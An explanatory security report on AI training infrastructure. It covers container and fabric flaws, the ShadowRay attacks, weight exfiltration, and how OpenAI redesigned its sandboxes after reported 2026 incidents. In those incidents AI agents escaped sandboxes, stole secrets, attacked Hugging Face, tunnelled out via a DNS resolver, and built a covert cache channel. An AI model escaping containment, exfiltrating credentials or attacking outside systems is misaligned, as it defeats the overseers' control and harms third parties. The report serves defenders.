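The 2024 flaw, which Wiz used in its tests of commercial platforms, was a gap between when the Toolkit checked a file and when it used it. A malicious image could exploit the gap to make the Toolkit attach the node's whole filesystem to the container. The container could only read these files, but it could also reach the local service that starts containers and use it to get full control of the node. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) urged users to update immediately.

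According to Wiz, the flaw affected more than 35% of cloud environments. Outsiders could have attacked a smaller share, because an attacker had to get a malicious image onto the node. The flaw was most dangerous at cloud providers that ran customers' images on shared machines.

NVIDIA's first patch did not fully fix the vulnerability, as Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* also reported. Operators who installed it in September 2024 remained vulnerable until they updated again. The UAE Cyber Security Council listed Toolkit 1.17.4 and GPU Operator 24.9.2 as the fixed versions.

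The July 2025 flaw was simpler: a privileged NVIDIA program inherited environment variables from the container image, and an attacker could use them to make the program load malicious code. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* gives its severity as 9.0 out of 10. Wiz points out that even a node that can't be reached from the internet can be at risk, because the attack arrives inside an image. A closed training cluster is therefore vulnerable if it accepts images that someone could have tampered with. At OpenAI, an agent tried to plant such an image in the package mirror.

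Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as affected, but GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* lists affected versions only up to 25.3.0. GCVE is probably right, because Wiz's instructions for replacing the Toolkit are for GPU Operator versions before 25.3.1. Administrators who are unsure can check the Toolkit version.

The 2024 flaw did not affect clusters that used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a different method of giving containers access to devices. But on Toolkit versions before 1.17.5, the flaw of July 2025 affected only clusters that used CDI. An operator who switched to CDI to avoid the first flaw, without updating the Toolkit, would therefore have exposed the cluster to the second.

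In July 2026, NVIDIA disclosed another flaw caused by a gap between checking a file and using it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) rates its severity at 8.5 and describes an attack as difficult but possible with few privileges. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) recorded no known exploitation on the day of disclosure. Version 1.19.1, which Red Hat now ships, fixes the flaw. Clusters secured against the 2025 flaws but not updated since are vulnerable to it, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround for operators who can't update.

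Four flaws in under two years give operators good reason to expect another. Besides installing updates, they can accept only images from a trusted build system and check each image's fingerprint before it runs. Large training jobs often fill whole nodes, so operators can also dedicate each node to one job at a time, which is simpler than using the virtual machines Wiz recommends. Code that escapes from a container can then reach only that job's data and credentials on the node.

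### RDMA and the network between GPUs

Nodes in a training job usually exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA). Oracle says this lets one machine move data directly into another's memory, including GPU memory. According to OKD, an open-source distribution of Kubernetes, the network adapters transfer the data without passing it through the operating system. This saves time, but many clusters enforce network policy in the kernel, and a policy that filters packets there cannot filter data the adapters transfer directly.

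A pod with access to an RDMA device might reach a machine that the cluster's network policy forbids it to contact. To prevent this, the operator has to separate machines in the fabric, meaning the adapters and switches that connect them. Some clusters also let several pods on a node share one RDMA device. The fabric can't easily distinguish between those pods, so the operator should allow sharing only among pods whose owners trust one another.

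InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters, separates machines into partitions. A central program called the subnet manager decides which partitions each machine belongs to. Every ordinary packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit shows whether the machine is a full or limited member. According to NVIDIA's security guidelines for InfiniBand, a packet is accepted only if the sender and receiver have the same 15-bit number and at least one of them is a full member.

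Partitions can let two training jobs use the same storage server without letting the jobs reach each other. The nodes of each job can be full members of a partition for that job, while all the nodes are limited members of a storage partition in which only the server is a full member. Limited members can communicate with a full member but not with each other.

The partition key is easy to guess because its 15 bits allow only 32,768 values. The adapters and switches protect the partitions by checking each packet against a table of permitted partitions and discarding packets that don't match. Changing the table requires a separate management key, which the subnet manager and the hardware hold.

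NVIDIA designed several of these measures for clouds that give customers root on a whole machine, so they also apply to an intruder with node root. The adapter's firmware can block the machine from sending management packets, and the Secure Host setting prevents root from turning off that block. An operator can also have the neighbouring switch check partition keys, so that the check runs outside the node. A compromised adapter might still give a false identity. To detect this, the operator can give the subnet manager a file listing which device should be on each switch port.

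These keys do not encrypt data. In a 2026 article on InfiniBand, NVIDIA describes tenants as "cryptographically and logically separated", but it states in its own guidelines that the keys serve as access tokens and take no part in cryptography. It confirms in another article that they leave the data unencrypted. An operator worried about someone reading traffic at a switch needs encryption as well as partitions.

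NVIDIA also acknowledges in its 2026 article that operators underuse these features because fewer people understand InfiniBand than Ethernet. The company now offers three ready-made security profiles. "General" is for single-tenant clusters, "Bare Metal Cloud" separates tenants with partitions, and "Secured Bare Metal Cloud" also protects the management keys and limits management traffic. NVIDIA says the profiles reduce set-up time from hours or days to minutes.

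The General profile is a poor choice for an AI company training its own models if the same fabric also connects machines that run code written by AI agents, even if the company regards itself as a single tenant. OpenAI used one research environment for training and evaluation, and Amazon's sandboxes run in the same cluster as the GPUs that train the model. The operator can treat the sandbox nodes as a separate tenant or, better, leave them off the GPU fabric, since sandboxes on CPU nodes don't need it.

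Most large clusters have more than one network. GPU servers may connect to each other over InfiniBand or a special Ethernet network and use ordinary Ethernet for storage and outside connections, while NVLink joins the GPUs within a rack. Netris (2026) argues that the tenant boundaries on all these networks have to match and change together. If an operator reassigns a node to another tenant but updates only the Ethernet settings, the node may still have an InfiniBand connection to its former tenant. Netris recommends defining each tenant once and applying that definition to every network, as its own product does.

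Network settings cannot separate two tenants on the same server once one of them has root there. Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric* describes an Ethernet design in which an operator can assign individual GPUs, on one or several servers, to different tenants. This makes better use of expensive hardware, but an escape from one tenant's container puts other tenants' data on that server at risk. Giving each tenant whole servers avoids this problem but costs more.

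Partitions also don't protect the nodes of a job from one another. With RDMA, a machine also needs a memory key from its peer before it can read or write the peer's memory. The adapter enforces this, and even root on the receiving machine can't switch it off. But an intruder with root on a training node could probably use the keys that the node's job had already received. That could be enough to read or corrupt the data the nodes were exchanging, but it wouldn't by itself give the intruder root on another node.

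The fabric may therefore endanger the training run more than it endangers the other machines. An intruder who wanted to take over those machines would probably do better to use the scheduler, which exists to run code on every node.

### Schedulers and the ShadowRay attacks

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs across many machines. Users submit jobs through an interface, and Ray runs whatever code the jobs contain. When Ray runs on Kubernetes, a job can start inside pods that already exist. The Kubernetes API server then receives no request for a new pod, so admission control does not check the job. The main protection therefore has to be at Ray's own interface.

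For years that interface did not require a login. In late 2023, security researchers reported this as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, in Ray versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, disputed the report because it had designed Ray for closed networks with trusted users. It therefore issued no patch, and many security scanners did not flag the disputed vulnerability.

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using the interface for at least seven months and named the attacks ShadowRay. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, dates the attacks from September 2023 to March 2024 and repeats Oligo's view that they were the first known attacks of their kind on AI workloads. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters and estimated that the machines attackers might have controlled were worth almost $1 billion.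 That figure is the value of the hardware, not the victims' losses.

The attackers mostly used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency, but the credentials there could have given them access to other systems. Oligo found production database passwords, cloud credentials, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. One private key could be used to log in remotely to every machine in its cluster. In another case, the program that manages Ray on Kubernetes had administrator permissions, so an attacker who controlled it could have moved from a Ray job to the whole Kubernetes cluster. Narrower permissions would have limited that damage, as they would have for the storage plug-in at Hugging Face.

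Attackers used the same weakness in a larger campaign in 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first attacks. That count includes servers that nobody had broken into and decoys set up by researchers to attract attackers, so it is not the number of victims. One of the compromised clusters had more than 1,000 active nodes and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent.

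Once the attackers could submit a job, they had Ray run their program on every working node in the cluster. The scheduler accepted this as an ordinary request, so the attackers did not have to escape a container, steal a node's credentials or find a flaw in another machine. They then used the compromised clusters to search the internet for other exposed Ray servers and attack them. A login on the job interface or a firewall in front of it would have stopped them from submitting the job.

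Removing the attackers' tools from the internet was less effective. GitLab, which had hosted the tools, closed the attackers' account on 5 November 2025, but five days later the attackers were using GitHub. When GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours. Anyone could still submit jobs to the exposed clusters.

On 26 November 2025, Ray 2.52.0 introduced an option to require a token for submitting jobs. The option was off by default, which the US National Vulnerability Database recorded as a separate flaw in *CVE-2025-34351 Detail*. According to the Ray project, version 2.59 turns the requirement on by default for clusters that run on a single machine, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. Operators of earlier versions have to turn it on themselves, and those on versions before 2.52.0 have to upgrade first.

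Ray's token blocks outsiders but does not limit what an intruder can do from inside the cluster. Every node and every user's computer has the same token. Ray stores it as plain text by default, and it never expires. Anyone with root on one node can copy it and submit a job to all the others. Slurm, a scheduler that many research clusters use, is often set up similarly, with the same secret key on every machine.

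An operator can limit the damage by creating a separate Ray cluster, with its own token, for each job or team. A stolen token then gives access only to machines that were already working together, and deleting the cluster when the job ends makes the token useless. Revoking a token during a long job is harder, because a Ray cluster keeps one token for its whole life and replacing it means restarting the cluster. A firewall should allow only the machines that need to submit jobs to reach the interface. Writing for Anyscale, Saglam (2026) warns in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that every machine inside the network boundary is in effect authorized to submit work, and advises operators to draw that boundary as tightly as they can.

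Saglam's article describes a separate flaw that put developers' own computers at risk. If a developer running Ray opened a malicious web page, the page could run commands on the computer. Ray 2.52.0 fixed this in November 2025. On 17 August 2026, CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to act. The attack could also threaten a training cluster, because developers who submit jobs there need a copy of the cluster's token. Requiring a token on the developer's own Ray installation also blocks the attack, because the web page can't read that token.

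### Shared storage and model weights

In the 2025 ShadowRay campaign, one compromised server had access to a shared network file system with a 240 GB archive of source code, models and datasets, which Lumelsky and Elbaz describe as several years of the company's work. They do not report that the attackers copied the archive, but nothing on the server prevented the attackers from reading it.

The danger depends on how the storage system identifies its users. Under the traditional settings of NFS, a common system for sharing files between Linux machines, each node sends the requesting user's ID number, and the storage server accepts it without proof. This is reasonable if the operator controls every node, but an intruder with root on one node can send any user's number to read or change that user's files. Many NFS servers don't give a node's root user administrator rights, but this doesn't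 stop root from posing as another user.

A storage server can instead require each user to prove their identity with a short-lived credential from a central login service. An attacker with root on a node can still steal credentials from the users and jobs on that node, but can't forge them for jobs elsewhere. The operator can also give each job's nodes access only to that job's folders, with the server or the fabric enforcing the limit. Training data can be read-only, since training jobs don't need to change it.

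Checkpoints are harder to protect because the job has to both read and write them. An intruder who can write to them could ruin a training run or quietly alter the model. Storage that keeps earlier versions and stops training nodes from deleting them would protect against losing the run.

An intruder could also use some checkpoints to reach other nodes. Lumelsky and Elbaz found model weights in pickle files, which can contain code. If an intruder on one node replaced such a checkpoint, every node that loaded it after a restart could run the intruder's code. The published accounts of ShadowRay don't describe this attack, but the pickle format makes it possible. The safetensors format, which Hugging Face promotes, prevents it by storing only data. A fingerprint of each checkpoint, kept where training nodes can't change it, would also reveal a replacement, but not a bad checkpoint that the job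 itself had saved.

Encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but a training node must decrypt them to use them, so an attacker with root on that node can read whatever part of the model it holds. Keeping the weights on fewer machines helps. Evaluation sandboxes like METR's do not need them.

The size of the weights gives defenders some time. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is 800 GB. An intruder could copy it in about 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If a firewall outside the nodes limited all outbound traffic from the cluster to 100 megabits per second, the same copy would take almost 18 hours. At that rate, an intruder could have taken about 31% of the weights in the 5 hours 34 minutes between the first alert and the shutdown at OpenAI on 19 July.

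This margin disappears if the intruder can shrink the model first. Storing each parameter in half a byte, a common way to fit large models on smaller machines with some loss of quality, would reduce the copying time to about four and a half hours. A limit low enough to protect the weights may also be too low for a cluster that downloads and uploads large datasets. The operator can set a separate, lower limit on outbound traffic, since training data mostly comes in and stolen weights have to go out.

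## OpenAI's rebuilt research environment and other sandbox designs

After July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt its research environment with limits on outbound traffic that do not depend on the node alone. The design assumes that an attacker could compromise any single workload, supporting service or node, even through an unknown flaw. An attacker who controlled a whole cluster should still have few or no routes out.

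OpenAI described the design in August. On 20 September an agent got past its network restrictions, and in October the company moved the training of its most advanced models into an offline environment.

### The August design

On 20 July, OpenAI required a microVM for every research workload and denied all outbound traffic. The lasting rules are more selective. OpenAI says high-risk or untrusted code from models must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also applies the isolation rule to software that an agent could compromise through a model's output. A grading program that opens files written by an agent would be an example.

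These workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service. If a task needs web content, they can get it only from a service that supplies stored copies. Other research workloads may use the same service, sometimes to fetch live pages, but OpenAI decides this case by case.

Two sets of network controls enforce the limits, one at the sandbox and the other in the cluster's infrastructure. An agent that takes over the machine beneath its sandbox may be able to remove the first set, but it would still have to defeat the gateways and firewalls in the second, which are elsewhere.

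OpenAI also added controls to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries, because a firewall gives little protection if they can open a route around it. On 19 July, agents had used stolen credentials to create public load balancers.

OpenAI has removed the package mirror from the container service and is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that sandboxes can reach. It has also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that an account holds even when it doesn't need them.

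Allowing only approved destinations is safer than listing what to forbid. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands, in which between 69% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the method. But limits on destinations can also be bypassed. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported that the security start-up AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a commercial product for running code in isolation. An agent could make an approved server pass information to an unapproved one, without the sandbox itself ever connecting to the unapproved server. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Vercel told AIR that it needed time to work out a fix.

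The new rules delayed training at OpenAI. The company reports that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. A significant number of workloads for Astra, its next model, were also waiting to move to the new environment.

### The escape of 20 September

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that a month later, an agent working on an information-search task sent queries to a public chatbot, although it was not supposed to have internet access. It sent them through a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI acknowledged "a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

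The resolver provided a route to the internet, as the package mirror had in July, and a test of direct connections would again have missed it. A resolver that answered only for internal names and never forwarded queries to the internet would have closed this route.

OpenAI designed its controls so that compromising one supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet. In September the agent apparently didn't have to compromise the resolver, because resolvers normally forward queries. The design covered service failures, but someone still had to notice that this service was a way out.

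OpenAI stopped running its most capable models and paused their training for the second time in less than three months. It said training would stay paused until it had confirmed the fix and done more red-teaming, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Kahn also reports that Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

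### The offline environment

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it will no longer let its frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline environment with several layers of isolation around it.

Working offline removes the problem of choosing safe destinations, but it makes more work for researchers, who have to copy the necessary packages, pages and data into the environment before a task begins. If they forget something, an agent may again face an impossible task, the situation that led many agents to look for a way out in July.

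OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new boundaries with a large amount of computing power. The agents escaped hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) also reports that they exploited software vulnerabilities and gained access to restricted networks. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, agents in separate microVMs also communicated through the processor they shared.

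It is better for a company to find such weaknesses itself than to learn of them from a victim. But the number found is weak evidence of how many are left, and OpenAI chose both the attackers and the targets.

No outside organisation appears to have published a test of the new environment. METR and Redwood Research did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. CrowdStrike helped identify improvements, but that is different from attacking the finished system. A useful independent test would give testers root on a node inside the environment and see whether they could get out, because the design is supposed to contain an attacker with that access.

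### Containers, gVisor, microVMs and confidential containers

OpenAI chose virtual machines for its untrusted code, which is one of several ways to strengthen the barrier between a sandbox and its node. These methods differ in what an attacker has to defeat and in how well they work with GPUs.

| Design | What escaping code must defeat | What remains exposed | Main cost | GPU support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
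| Ordinary container | The container's restrictions, often through a flaw in the shared kernel or the runtime | Most of the node's kernel | Very little | Full, through privileged software on the node |
| gVisor | gVisor's imitation kernel, then the restrictions around it | A smaller part of the node's kernel | Slower file access and kernel requests | Many NVIDIA computing tasks, through the node's own driver |
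| MicroVM | Usually the sandbox's own kernel, then the software that runs the virtual machine | Virtual devices, the node's virtualization code and the shared processor | Memory for another kernel, and nodes that can run virtual machines | None in Firecracker's standard design; whole GPUs in some other systems |
| Confidential container | Much the same as for a microVM | Much the same, plus flaws in the processor's protections | Special processors and a service that checks them | Only recent data-centre GPUs with a confidential mode |

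gVisor handles most of a program's kernel requests itself, so the program has less opportunity to exploit a flaw in the node's kernel. It suits clusters whose nodes are already virtual machines, because it does not need to start another virtual machine inside the first. Programs that open many small files, as software builds do, can run noticeably slower.

GPU access weakens gVisor's isolation because gVisor passes a program's GPU requests to the driver on the node. A flaw in that driver, or in the software that sets up the container, can then let the program escape the sandbox. The NVIDIA flaw that Wiz tested worked against gVisor for a related reason.

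Amazon designed Firecracker, its microVM software, to add less than about 5 MB of memory per machine, apart from what the sandbox itself uses, and to start a program in about an eighth of a second. Amazon's training service once ran 11,858 sandboxes at the same time, and for that many the overhead would total around 60 GB across the cluster. Each sandbox would also need memory for its own kernel.

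Firecracker saves memory and reduces risk by leaving out most of the virtual devices of an ordinary virtual machine. The Trail of Bits experiment shows the risk of leaving extra components in. One of the agent's escapes used flaws in a small library that connects virtual machines to a network, and the researcher had not known the library was there. The agent also found a flaw in the virtual display but could not use it because the researcher had switched the display off.

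Ordinary microVMs protect the node from the pod, but they don't stop root on the node from reading the pod's memory. Confidential containers prevent this by running each pod in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts. Before a service releases a password to the pod, it can check a signed statement from the processor that the expected software is running.

This second kind of protection could limit lateral movement, since an intruder with root on a node might be unable to read the credentials of the other pods there. The benefit disappears if the kubelet delivers those credentials in the usual way, because they then pass through the node before they reach the encrypted memory. The protection also doesn't help a pod that itself runs an attacker's code. The first Hugging Face worker exposed its own credentials, and encrypted memory would not have prevented that.

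A cluster can use different designs for different workloads. Sandboxes on CPU nodes can run in microVMs, while a trusted training job uses ordinary containers on whole GPU nodes. An agent's code fits neither design well if it needs a GPU. The safest arrangement for it is probably a virtual machine with its own GPU, on a node that holds no other tenant's work.

### Sandboxes at UK AISI and in Kubernetes

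UK AISI publishes its sandboxing tools so other evaluators can examine and reuse them. Its evaluation framework, Inspect, keeps the program that calls the model outside the sandbox, as METR's platform does. UK AISI rates the isolation an evaluation needs in three respects: which tools the model can use, how firmly the sandbox is separated from its host, and what it can reach over the network. A quiz needs almost no isolation, while a hacking test may need strong isolation in all three respects.

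The framework's Kubernetes plugin, which METR also uses, runs sandboxes under gVisor by default. The sandboxes have no internet access unless the task's author lists the domains it needs. UK AISI has another plugin that creates virtual machines for tasks that require complete machines.

These defaults would have helped against a kernel flaw like the one at OpenAI, although gVisor doesn't block every such flaw. A list of permitted domains has the same weakness as any other allowlist. If the task's author permits a site that accepts uploads or forwards requests, an agent can send information out through it.

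Kubernetes developers have also been working on Agent Sandbox. Kubernetes already handles large groups of interchangeable pods well, but an agent often needs a single pod that keeps its name and files throughout a task. Agent Sandbox adds an object for this kind of pod, and an operator can keep a pool of sandboxes ready so agents don't have to wait for one to start.

Agent Sandbox relies on the operator to choose an isolating runtime, such as gVisor or Kata Containers, which runs pods in small virtual machines. If the operator doesn't choose such a runtime, the sandbox is an ordinary container.

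The feature can also narrow the permissions of the program that requests sandboxes. An administrator can write a template and let the program request copies of it, instead of letting it create arbitrary pods. An intruder who stole the program's token could not use it to create a privileged pod unless the program was also allowed to edit the template or create pods directly.

### Detection and the power to stop

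Barriers that eventually fail are still useful if they give responders time. OpenAI is adding sensors to its nodes that look for unusual behaviour, such as a program gaining privileges it should not have. It is also standardising how it records network activity, changes to cloud permissions and requests to the systems that manage its clusters.

A sensor on the node may detect a program opening another pod's token, and the API server's log records the token's later use. The security company Elastic recommends combining both kinds of record to look for bulk reading of Secrets, unexpected token requests and new privileged pods. It advises keeping alerts for this activity on even for approved agents, because a trusted program may be doing the damage.

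Elastic matched its detection rules to the known stages of the Hugging Face intrusion and demonstrated its alert-sorting tool on a replay. The replay used public reports and mock data, so it can't show how often the rules would catch a real intruder or how many false alarms they would raise.

OpenAI is also adding tripwires based on deception. A common example is a decoy credential, which looks like a real password or key but opens nothing and raises an alarm if anyone tries to use it. Legitimate programs have no reason to use it, so false alarms are rare and the system can call a responder directly. At Hugging Face, automated systems detected the intrusion, but nobody on duty got a call. A clearer signal might have changed that.

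OpenAI also monitors the models themselves, running small detectors on a model's internal activity as it produces each token. If the detectors find something suspicious, more capable automated investigators examine the model's reasoning and actions. The company estimates that this monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models it covers.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since many agents discussed the attack openly in their reasoning. But in June an alert led responders to the right evaluation, and they let it continue. Staff must now pause any activity that triggers a severe alert unless they can show the alert is false, and this rule may matter as much as the monitoring.

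OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to a Japanese news report on the announcement, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, the company can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI has also been building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, so responders don't have to find each run.

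The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something, and staff then have 30 minutes to decide, so a model could continue for about an hour even if both targets were met. Stopping it after an hour would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, where almost four hours passed between the first confirmed command and node root. In the attack that Microsoft's researchers described, credentials left the cluster after 86 seconds, which only an automatic stop could have prevented.

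Stopping a model doesn't remove the programs it has started or revoke the credentials it has copied. At Hugging Face, however, the agents' program on the workers kept polling for new instructions, so it would have done little once the agents stopped.

### Which measures would have interrupted the July incidents

The judgements in this table are inferences from the published timelines. Neither company has rerun the incidents with the new controls in place.

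| Stage in July | Measure most likely to interrupt it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet through OpenAI's mirror | No service that connects both to sandboxes and to the internet | Overlooked services, such as the resolver in September |
| An agent gains root on the virtual machine beneath its sandbox | A stronger sandbox inside the virtual machine | Shared services such as the mirror, through which the agent reached the internet after outbound controls had refused a direct connection |
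| A Hugging Face worker reveals its credentials | A separate pod without credentials for opening datasets | Flaws in whatever receives the converted data |
| An agent creates a privileged pod at Hugging Face | Admission control | Existing pods with broad access |
| An agent reads Hugging Face's Secrets | Narrow roles, with a decoy as an alarm | Secrets that the stolen identity needs for its normal work |
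| Agents enrol devices in Hugging Face's private network | Proof of each device's identity, or a limit on enrolments | Approved machines that an intruder already controls |
| Agents escape the mirror's container at OpenAI | Removal of the mirror, or a microVM around it | Credentials inside the container |
| Agents read 956 secrets at OpenAI | Narrow access rules, or an immediate halt after the first alert | Entries that agents read before the halt |
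| Agents create public load balancers at OpenAI | A boundary that research credentials cannot change | Misuse of connections that already exist |

Removing the mirror would have had the greatest effect. Without a connection to the internet, the agents could not have attacked Hugging Face. They also started from the mirror on 19 July. They might have found another route, as an agent did in September, but they would have had to start again.

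MicroVMs would have made less difference than their role in the new design suggests. Running the mirror in a microVM could have blocked the kernel attack, but it would not have stopped the agents from using the mirror to reach the internet. At Hugging Face, the agents took credentials from inside a pod and then made requests that the API server accepted, and stronger isolation around the pod would not have prevented either step.

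Hugging Face also couldn't have relied on any of OpenAI's controls. An attacker who runs a capable model on their own computers won't shut it down when it misbehaves. The useful measures for a company in that position are its own, particularly separate handling of untrusted files, narrow permissions and alerts that reach someone at the weekend.

### Whether better security is enough

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI suffered an ordinary failure to keep systems separate. Security engineers have worked on sandboxes for more than 30 years, and browser designers already assume that attackers will sometimes escape one. OpenAI gave isolated agents a shared service with an internet connection. Because many of them used one credential, the service treated them as a single user. Horatau attributes much of the agents' apparently remarkable ability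 to an environment that made the attack possible.

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR staff who investigated the incident, calls it a "losing battle" to concentrate only on securing the test environment. Cotra argues that companies can improve their sandboxes, but in six months their agents will be much more capable, and agents with the same motives will search hard for any remaining holes. Cotra wants developers, researchers and governments to agree on minimum standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat on tests.

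Horatau's account fits the July evidence well. The agents found at least four previously unknown flaws in the mirror, but those flaws would have mattered much less if the mirror had been offline. Many of the other failures were familiar: a shared credential, an alert that responders dismissed, a stolen signing key that still worked and, most likely, a kernel missing an available patch.

The September escape is harder to interpret. It partly supports Horatau, because attackers have misused name resolution to carry information for decades and an experienced engineer could have anticipated the gap. But it happened at a company that had just paused its training, spent weeks on the problem and used its own models to look for weaknesses. Engineers can know every precaution and still fail to apply all of them consistently in an environment that keeps changing. OpenAI notes that several unrelated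 changes can combine to create a gap.

Known precautions don't address every weakness found. The agent at Trail of Bits found new flaws in fully updated virtual machine software, and OpenAI's red team escaped hardened virtual machines. Horatau would presumably recommend adding independent layers of defense, so that one new flaw isn't enough to allow an escape.

Suppose an agent has to defeat three independent barriers and has a 1% chance against each. It gets through all three once in a million attempts, so if 10,000 agents try once each, there is about a 1% chance that any escape. If better agents have a 10% chance against each barrier, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and about ten of the 10,000 would escape. Making each barrier ten times easier to defeat therefore makes escape a thousand times more likely. Real barriers often share software or mistakes, which makes escape more likely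 still.

This supports Cotra's concern about barriers that depend on software having no exploitable flaws. The concern applies less to measures that remove something an agent could use, because even a more capable agent can't steal a credential that isn't on the node or send data through a cable that doesn't exist. But designers can't remove everything from a useful training environment. The model has to receive tasks and return answers, a program has to grade the answers, and somebody has to be able to manage the machines.

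Changing the agents' behaviour has limits too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make models more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym. If that reduction applied equally to the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, about seven would remain, and a few agents were enough to find most of the important routes. Evaluators also switch off some safeguards on purpose.

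Horatau is therefore probably right that known practice could have prevented the July intrusion, but the same practice may not contain the next generation of agents. Containment is still necessary despite Cotra's argument, because nobody can yet test a model's motives reliably enough to do without it. An operator can act on both arguments by removing credentials and connections first, and by treating any attempt to get past the remaining barriers, even a failed one, as a reason to stop training.
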